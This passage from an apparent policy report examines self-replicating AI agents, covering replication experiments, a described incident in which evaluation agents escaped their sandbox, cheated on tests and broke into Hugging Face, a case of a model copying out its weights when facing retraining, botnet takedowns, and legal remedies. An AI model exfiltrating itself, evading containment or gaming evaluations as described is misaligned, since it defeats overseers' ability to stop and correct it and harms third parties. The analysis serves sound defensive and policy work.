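| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 30% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying under pressure. The results support a narrower conclusion, that excess copying was common and depended heavily on the situation. A model that was restrained in one scenario could be the most wasteful in the other. The agents were pursuing the goals they had been given with a tool they had permission to use, and the scoring in the second scenario even required an agent to set up a separate group of copies beyond the reach of the removals. Making nine copies where three would do is poor judgement and could run up a large bill, but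 it is not evidence that an agent wants to survive.

The researchers looked for such a motive by adding constraints to the first scenario. OpenAI's o4-mini had made copies in nine of ten runs. It did so in two of ten when they forbade the use of cluster resources, and in three of ten when they also said that failure would lead to its shutdown. They interpret the increase as survival pressure overriding a restriction, but the difference is only one run. They also write that the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten runs.

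Zhang and colleagues defend the use of artificial scenarios by comparing them to crash tests and arguing that simple conditions make it possible to tell what caused a behaviour. They add that many individual developers give agents this kind of direct control over their own clusters. The copies of open-weight models included the weights, but the copies of closed models included only the agent's software, so the model's developer could still have stopped all of those copies.

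AISI found no spontaneous attempts, which is compatible with these results because an agent that adds copies to fix a slow service is carrying out its assigned task. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer to showing a motive. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. The behaviour needed a specific trigger, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. They expect training on long tasks to encourage one, since an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running.

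### Scarce hardware

A copy needs a machine that can run the model. Qwen3.5-122B requires two of Nvidia's H100 processors, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable hardware. They think the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both powerful enough and vulnerable, a step they did not test.

They reply that the obstacle is shrinking. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than its larger relative and needs only one A100. It is also small enough to run on a top gaming graphics card, by a threshold from Epoch AI. More machines could host a copy of a smaller model, so each copy would have more chances to replicate.

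In October 2026, Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from copying themselves on household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic said such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Millions of these devices are online, and many owners never update or check them, so a copy would have more devices to spread to and more time before it was found.

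*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), published the following month, describes a test in which 34 models had to write code that would let them replicate. An attempt succeeded only if the copy made a working copy of its own. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attempt because its provider's content filter blocked the request. Two of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own hardware did.

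The boundary is close to what a home computer can hold, and a smart oven has far less memory. A model small enough for the oven would need to become much more capable without growing, or follow code that a stronger model had written in advance. The second route is much closer to conventional malware, and for that reason Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

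### Companies stopped treating self-copying as a trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI both once listed self-copying among the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards, but by May 2026 neither still did, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a tier of stricter security and deployment rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those rules, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved self-copying from the "tracked" capabilities to a research category, where it can no longer hold up a release.

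There is a case for the changes, though they look careless because measured ability was rising quickly at the time. A closed model can copy itself only if its weights leave the developer's servers, so a company might reasonably focus on guarding the weights and watching for the hacking skills needed to steal them. A capability threshold would also flag models that can perform the steps but show no inclination to. But AISI's and Palisade's results give less and less reason to rely on models being unable to copy themselves, so more depends on keeping the weights secure.

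The thresholds made no difference for open-weight models because they applied only to the companies that adopted them. Every working copy in Palisade's experiments ran on Qwen, whose weights Alibaba had already published.

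## Stopping agents, from botnets to OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Stopping a self-copying agent means stopping every copy, and how hard that is depends largely on how many people control the machines running the copies. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI controlled the model and the computers that ran it, so one company could end the attack. A botnet is a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge and controlled remotely. Companies and police have broken up several botnets by working together, and stopping an agent built on an open-weight model could take similar cooperation.

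### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a program and bring back a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, because filters that block hacking would have hidden what they could do. The agents in the attack ran on two closed models. About 95% used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

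Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues, of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, think they mainly wanted information about the scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers,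 but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

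### Who noticed, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules during training | A team at OpenAI saw some of it |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
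| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server | OpenAI found that agents had taken it over, cancelled their credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response from OpenAI yet |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stopped running | Nobody has explained why |
| 13 July | The remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out and contacted the cloud company Modal |
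| 19 July, 12:03 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked new launches of the test |

OpenAI had its first clear chance to stop the agents 22 days before it did so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In response to the July outage, OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the managers in charge of the response did not know that the agents were communicating with one another. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet.

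Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its engineers recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to their timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They first tried to analyse the records with leading closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked requests full of real attack code, so they switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

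Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it did not know whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that it had found during its investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

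The largest fall in the agents' activity came before anyone had deliberately stopped them. Many agents shut down early on 12 July, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them. It is therefore unclear how well Hugging Face's lockout would have worked against the full group.

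### Why OpenAI could stop them

OpenAI developed and operated the agents and, for practical purposes, hosted them. Its staff ended the test runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and closed 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported that every workload on that family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. The agents had used a hijacked program on Modal's cloud as a base for the attack, but the model ran at OpenAI, so nothing outside the company could continue the attack by itself once the runs ended.

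Even so, five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first runs being stopped. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, staff found one more version of the model still running with little traffic. Finding every copy will be even harder for outsiders who have to search many companies' machines.

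OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

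If the same agents had run on an open-weight model on servers rented by a stranger, Hugging Face could still have locked them out on 13 July, and Modal could still have closed the hijacked program. But no company could have done what OpenAI did on 19 July. Hugging Face would have had to trace the agents to their servers, ask the host to act, and start again if the agents appeared elsewhere.

Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread to thousands of computers. The student could not call it back, and administrators across the internet had to analyse it and clean their own machines. Later worms were also designed to take commands from their makers, which gave defenders a communication link to cut.

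### Conficker, contained but never removed

Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It turned off updates and antivirus protection on each machine. To receive orders, every infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names each day and tried to contact them. Its author only had to register one of those names in advance and put instructions there.

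In early 2009 companies, universities and government agencies formed the Conficker Working Group, which combined what its members controlled:

1. Researchers took the worm's code apart and calculated which names it would try on future dates.
2. Registries, which run domains such as .com, and registrars, which sell names in them, blocked those names or registered them first.
3. The group directed some of the names to its own servers, so that infected machines contacted the defenders, who could count them.
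4. Security companies released scanners to find infected machines, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the author.
5. Internet providers and owners had to clean the machines themselves.

The author responded with a version that calculated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, of which each infected machine tried 500. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) describes how ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, helped keep the blocking going for nearly a year. The longer list partly helped defenders, because a single name they failed to block would reach only about 1% of infected machines in a day (500/50,000), compared with almost all of them under the old list. Missing one name every day for a month would reach about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, which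 made domain names less important.

According to Route Fifty (2011), over 30 companies and registrars took part in the Conficker Working Group, while the US government contributed little. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with participants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reports that nearly all the participants interviewed thought the group had kept the worm's author from benefiting from it. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group saw not cleaning the infected computers as its biggest failure, and nobody had identified the author.

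The success also had limits. In April 2009 a new version became active on already infected machines. According to ICANN, it removed itself on 3 May but left the connections between the machines in place. The working group could not send the machines a command to remove the worm, because Conficker accepted only updates signed with its author's secret key.

Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the group began blocking the names. By then the attackers had abandoned the botnet. Countries with national clean-up campaigns had done no measurably better than others. The infected machines did little harm because they needed orders to act and never received any.

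### Emotet, removed and rebuilt

Police had more success against Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the machines it had infected. German investigators opened a case in August 2018. In January 2021 police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of several hundred servers that ran the botnet.

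It was important to seize the servers together, because the operators could have used any that remained to move the infected machines to other servers. Police then redirected the infected machines to servers under police control and sent them an update through Emotet's own channel. The update disabled Emotet, then deleted it on 25 April 2021. The people fighting Conficker could not do this, because they controlled the domain names but did not have the author's key.

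The investigation that shut Emotet down took nearly two and a half years, and the botnet stayed offline for less than ten months. In November 2021 its operators began rebuilding it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, whose infected machines downloaded a new version of Emotet. Ukrainian police had searched the homes of people who maintained the servers, but enough of the group remained free to start again. The update sent to infected machines did delete the old program from those that received it.

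Agent software has update channels too. Thousands of Automatons were checking for new versions within days of their launch, so Conway Research could in principle have sent out a version that stopped them. This would work only on agents whose operators install updates without reviewing them. Anyone can copy the open-source code and remove the update check, and an agent that can edit its own harness could remove it too.

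### What each company can cut off

Blocking a botnet's domain names separates the infected machines from their controller. An open-weight agent may have no controller, so the useful targets are what it needs to keep running and to reach people.

| Provider | What it can cut off | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Host of a rented server | The agent or model on that machine | Copies rented from other companies |
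| Cryptocurrency exchange | Money held with it, and conversion into ordinary currency | A wallet whose key the agent holds |
| Stablecoin issuer | Its own tokens in a particular wallet | Other cryptocurrencies |
| Card or payment company | Future card payments and payouts to the owner | Rent already paid, or paid in cryptocurrency |
| Mail provider | The address, and the sign-up codes and password resets sent to it | Accounts where the agent is already logged in |
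| Model repository | New downloads of the weights | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Domain registrar | The name of the agent's website | The machine behind it |
| Home internet provider | The agent's connection | The computer itself |

These measures work at different speeds. A host can stop an agent at once. An exchange or card company only stops new money coming in, so an agent that has paid for a month's hosting can run until the month ends. If the agent pays its owner a share of its income, blocking those payouts hurts the owner but may leave the agent with more to spend.

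A mail provider has more influence over an agent than the table suggests, because many other accounts depend on an email address. Without one, an agent would struggle to pass a login check after a restart or open a replacement account. Losing the address matters most to an agent that has to do business with strangers, such as Sami, the OpenLife agent. An agent that only posts to an account it is already logged in to might not notice the loss for weeks.

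Hugging Face's role as a repository is the weakest of these. Removing a model after an agent began to spread would mainly affect new copies. Agents that download the weights for each new machine, as some did in Palisade's tests, would have to send them from an existing copy instead, which is easier for defenders to spot. But other sites would probably host the model by then, and removing it would inconvenience every legitimate user. A repository could also use its download records to tell investigators which server had fetched the weights just before an attack.

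### Rented, hijacked and home computers

When an agent runs on a rented server, its victims would naturally ask the hosting company to shut it down. A victim's logs usually show the IP address of the machine that contacted it, and that address belongs to the host. The agent's operator may be untraceable unless the law requires cloud firms to identify their customers, but the host can switch off the machine without knowing who rented it.

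Several hosts take longer than one. Suppose an agent has copies with five companies, and each takes three days on average to act on a complaint, independently of the others. The last copy would then go after about 6.9 days on average:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 6.9

With ten companies the average is only about 8.8 days, so spreading across more hosts gains the agent little time by itself. But a surviving copy could use those days to start another. If all five companies acted on the same day, as the police did with Emotet, no copy would have time to do this.

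The owner of a hijacked machine could stop the agent but doesn't know it is there. Owners of infected computers were the worst part of the response to the Conficker worm, and many never cleaned their machines. Owners of machines that can run a capable model should do better, because those machines are usually expensive and in demand. A stranger's model that fills the graphics memory will slow the users' work or stop it from starting. An agent would be harder to notice on an idle machine, such as one in a university laboratory over the summer.

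If an agent runs on a home computer, there may be no one to ask to shut it down. The internet provider can disconnect the house, which stops the agent from reaching anyone, but most providers would want a court order or a clear breach of their terms. Police can seize the computer once they know the address. Electricity use is unlikely to reveal the agent, because a gaming card that draws 400 watts around the clock uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, about a third of what an average American home uses, and an electric car can use as much.

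Peer-to-peer computing markets fall between renting and home hardware. In a market such as Akash, anyone can rent out spare computers, customers pay in cryptocurrency, and a blockchain records the contracts. The owner of each machine can end its rental, but there may be no company that can close a customer's account across the whole market. Complaints then have to go to one small supplier at a time, and some suppliers will have no staff to read them. The large graphics processors that a strong model needs are scarcer there than ordinary servers, which limits where an agent could move.

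### How far the comparison with botnets holds

Hardware requirements help defenders. The Conficker worm took up less than a megabyte and ran on almost any unpatched Windows computer, while a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying the worm would take under a tenth of a second, and copying the model about 72 minutes. Far fewer machines can run the model, and their owners are more likely to notice it.

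An agent can reduce this burden by running its harness on many small machines that all call one copy of the model. This makes it more like Emotet, because the model's server becomes a central point that defenders can seize. At least until small models become much more capable, the agent can't be both easy to move and independent of any one server.

Agents are harder to stop because they can adapt. The working group could block Conficker's domain names in advance because the worm's code fixed the list. An agent has no such list, and it can look for another host when one refuses it or write a new program when someone blocks the old one. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet less than two days after the company rebuilt its server. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI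 then stopped the agents and removed the files and accounts. Conficker's leftover connections also showed the need for such cleanup.

The same incident is evidence that agents don't always adapt well. After Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one remaining agent mistook the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait. Another told the others that a credential no longer worked. Most of the coordinating agents had gone by then, so the remaining agents may have been less organised, but they were still among the most capable models in existence. An open-weight agent at the time would probably have adapted less well.

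A more serious difference between botnets and agents is what happens after they lose contact with their operators. Blocking Conficker's author was the working group's greatest success because the infected machines had no goal of their own. An agent keeps its goal in its files and acts on it without further orders. Cutting off the operator of an abandoned agent therefore achieves nothing, and with an unleashed agent it may cut off the only person who could be persuaded to stop it. Defenders have to reach the machine the agent runs on, or cut off the agent's income and wait for its funds to run out.

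Defenders also need a reason to cooperate. They had one with Conficker, which infected millions of computers, and with Emotet, which was clearly criminal and cost its victims a lot of money. A single agent that harasses one person would not bring 30 companies together. Scott Shambaugh had no way to find the machine behind the MJ Rathbun account, and GitHub, which might have had the machine's internet address, would not normally give it to a private complainant. Without an identifier that links an account to its operator or host, someone in his position can get the account closed but cannot stop the agent from opening another.

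## What existing law can reach

Scott Shambaugh could not find the machine running the agent that attacked him, but a court could have helped him search. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to order a platform to hand over its records on an account. At best this identifies a person or an address, and the victim must still find a way to stop the agent.

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous person rents a server with one A100 graphics processor in June 2026 from a hosting company outside both the EU and the United States. They pay in stablecoins, install an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and start an agent. The agent advertises holiday flats that don't exist, answers questions in any language and collects deposits. By September it has taken $300,000, or $200 each from 1,500 people in the EU and the United States. The operator moves $260,000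 out of the agent's wallet and never logs in again. The remaining $40,000 covers about three years of server rent at $36 a day.

The law might punish someone for this, compensate the victims or halt the agent. Its reach in late 2026 depends on the party:

| Party | Punish | Compensate | Halt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, for fraud, if police can identify them | Yes, if they are found with money left | Only if they still have access and obey |
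| Developer of the model | Only for breaking its own duties | Very unlikely | No, regulators can only restrict new downloads |
| Host | Rarely, unless it knew and did nothing | Rarely | Yes, if an authority in its own country can order it to act |

### The operator

Using an agent is no defence to fraud. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison in the United States, and every EU country punishes fraud. Victims live in both places, so prosecutors in both can open a case wherever the operator is. If the agent had also broken into people's accounts, prosecutors could also bring charges under computer-misuse laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

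Intent is harder to prove. US wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, but the operator may have told the agent only to earn as much as it could, and the agent may have come up with the fake flats itself. Prosecutors could argue that the operator suspected the truth and avoided finding out, and their case would be stronger if the operator took $260,000 without asking where it came from. An operator who started the agent, forgot about it and never touched the money would be hard to convict. Victims could still sue for negligence, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $200.

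The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques if their aim or effect is to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't depend on intent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator would have to argue that the harm was significant, which is easier for $300,000 lost across a group than for one lost deposit. The Act also applies to operators outside the EU when people inside it receive the system's output. It exempts personal, non-professional use, but someone running a scam for steady profit probably can't claim that exemption.

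Other duties in the Act would help control a neglected agent. Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, must assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and must monitor those systems and suspend any that become dangerous. The Week reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, while transparency rules already apply. The delay makes no difference to the fake flats, because high-risk status depends mainly on a system's purpose, such as hiring, marking exams or scoring credit, and fraud isn't on the list.

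EU regulators have said little to settle how the Act treats agents. The Week reports that they regard several agents working together as a single system for liability purposes, but it cites no document, and the Act contains no rules on compensating victims. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software with varying levels of autonomy, so it includes agents, though they have no category of their own. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that the EU built its framework for human operators and static software. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for agents, where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts. A rule that applies to the deployer works only if someone can identify which of those people deployed the agent.

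ITWeb goes further, arguing that existing law always works by finding the deployer and that an agent that funds and copies itself leaves nobody to sanction. This is too strong a claim about punishment, because somebody started the agent and is still responsible for any crime after disappearing. It is closer to true about stopping the agent, because a judgment against a missing person doesn't shut down a server.

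The money is easier to pursue than the operator. American prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against the $40,000 itself, without convicting anyone. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by 23 November 2026 lets courts confiscate criminal proceeds when a suspect has fled or died. Someone still has to obtain the wallet's secret key or persuade the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the tokens. If that worked, the victims would get back about 13 cents on the dollar. The agent would also be unable to pay its next bill, so of the remedies aimed at the operator, this one is the most likely to stop the agent.

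Forfeiture may be harder if an agent's assets sit in software that nobody controls. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the programs no one could alter or control were not property, so the Treasury could not block them under the law it had used. Tokens in an ordinary wallet clearly are property, so the ruling matters more for builders who would put an agent's own rules on a blockchain and give up the ability to control them.

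Banks may compensate some victims when courts can't. People who paid the deposit by credit card can usually dispute the charge, since they never received what they bought. People who sent a bank transfer themselves have much weaker rights in the EU and the United States, where refund rules mainly protect people whose money moved without their permission.

### The developer under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has set rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules also cover foreign companies that make a model available in the EU, including as a free download.

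A developer must normally write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases the weights under a genuinely open licence is exempt from the first two. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble lists models making copies of themselves among the systemic risks.

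Many Chinese open-weight models may fall below that line. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active at a time. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per active weight per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. Newer models have probably used more, and further training after the first stage also counts. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it can use. So a model that is unusually good at running agents could lose the exemption even if it took little computing power to train. V3 came out before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply.

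None of these duties makes the developer responsible for the fake flats. The Commission could fine it for a missing copyright policy or, above the threshold, for skipping safety tests. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company has no office or assets in the EU, and an exempt developer doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Some developers avoid the Act by excluding the EU from their licence, as Tencent has done with its Hunyuan models. That stops lawful businesses there from using the model but wouldn't stop a fraudster.

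The victims would get little from product liability law either. The EU's new directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to a scam. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the United States, a victim would have to convince a court that the developer caused the loss, even though a criminal chose to misuse the model.

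The Commission's strongest power for halting an agent is to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The developer can take down its download page but can't recall the copy on the rented server, and the operator who downloaded that copy no longer reads messages.

### US state laws and the size of a model

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. DeepSeek V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027,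 and a law in Illinois also cover only large developers.

These laws are meant to make leading companies disclose their risks and report accidents. A developer of a small but capable open-weight model has no duties under California's law, and neither does the operator of an agent, whichever model the agent runs on. Alibaba has more than enough revenue to count as a large developer under that law, but training a model with 27 billion weights is unlikely to have taken close to 10²⁶ operations.

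State officials can also use older laws. The Week reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law after the July attack on Hugging Face. This approach works well against a company with American offices, but a state court might not accept that it has jurisdiction over a Chinese developer whose only link to Alabama is a file that anyone can download.

Federal law offers less, because duties for frontier developers and mandatory kill switches still exist only as proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm briefing written after the midterm elections. In November the Commerce Department removed an export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That control never covered published weights, so removing it does not affect the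 agent with the fake flats.

### China's rules on open models and agents

A developer's home country has the most direct power over the developer. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to control harmful output, and many must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. They don't apply to services that aren't offered to the public there, so when a foreigner downloads the weights and runs them abroad, the measures cover neither the foreigner nor, for that use, the developer.

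China has issued warnings about open models but imposed few binding duties. A voluntary safety framework from September 2025 notes that flaws in an open model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can make malicious versions of it. The government could order a Chinese company to stop publishing weights, and the company would almost certainly obey. Existing copies would keep working, as they would after a request from the EU.

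Officials have handled agents in much the same way. In March 2026, during the OpenClaw craze, Chinese authorities published security warnings about the software and discouraged government offices and state-owned banks from installing it. These measures limit where people run agents, but they give no one a way to stop an agent already running abroad.

China is much stricter with hosts. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud bars companies from renting out servers or selling cloud services to customers who don't provide their real identity. If the operator had chosen a host in mainland China, the police would probably have the operator's name.

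### The host and the missing identity check

The host can end the scam by switching off one machine. Whether anyone can make the host do so, or find out who rented the machine, depends on the country. India, for example, has required server-rental companies since 2022 to collect customers' names and contact details and keep them for five years. In some other countries, a customer needs only a working payment method.

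The United States has considered an identity rule for almost six years without adopting one:

- In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify foreign customers.
- In January 2024, under President Biden, the department published a detailed proposal, which it had revised using comments gathered in 2021, according to BIS (2024), its Bureau of Industry and Security.
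- Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a page that tracks the rule, still lists it as being at the stage of processing those comments. No final rule has followed.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, the proposal would also have let the department block or set conditions on cloud use by customers it suspected of malicious hacking. The department could have used this power to halt an agent, but only one running on an American company's cloud.

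Without the rule, cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). CNAS accepts that providers probably know something about their biggest customers, but that knowledge can be of little use. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a Chinese university linked to the government used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement records.

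A newer rule has an identity check, but it is aimed at companies tied to China and certain other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for chips in data centres that give these companies large amounts of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million across one data centre or several linked ones. One A100 scores 4,992, so the rule starts at about 2,400 of them, while the agent with the fake flats uses one. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

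Identity checks would hinder an agent more than its operator. A careful criminal can buy a stolen passport scan, while agents failed every identity check in the tests cited in the attack-agent paper. If every host had checked identity, the operator could still have rented the first server, but the agent would have had trouble renting a second one by itself.

EU law gives investigators a faster way to find out who rented the machine. Since 18 August 2026, courts and prosecutors in most member states have been able to order an online service provider to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data is stored. This works only if the host offers its services in the EU. Such a host must also remove illegal content once it knows about it, or risk sharing liability. That rule clearly covers a web page advertising fake flats, but it applies less clearly to a program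 that rents computing from one company and sends its messages through others.

A host that does no business in Europe or America can ignore all of this. Prosecutors then have to ask its government for help, which can take months, though the host may act on an ordinary complaint much sooner. Regulators can have internet providers block the agent's website, but the agent can set up another. Even the host's cooperation may not be enough, because isolating one host may not stop an agent that uses several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* attributes this finding about isolation to a NIST workshop on AI incidents.

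### The October 2026 practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published the US government's first detailed advice on AI agents that act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and may also apply to those who deploy them.

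The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that break limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an example from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. Agents took unauthorised action against real people and projects in 10 of 122 runs. One used false identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it.

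Several of the practices would help with a long-running agent. Organisations should restrict any route by which an agent could copy its model's weights or use a model without monitoring, and build a way to shut the agent down quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by lawyers, lists further steps, including pausing similar agents and restarting only after checking that the shutdown mechanism works. Organisations should notify affected outsiders and, after making any reports the law requires, share details with NIST and the NSA.

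The definition leaves out the worst version of the fake flats case. If the operator ordered the fraud, the agent followed instructions, so there was no control incident. If the agent thought of the fraud itself, there may have been one, but the person who should respond has gone. If an operator deliberately sets no limits, the agent also has very little to violate.

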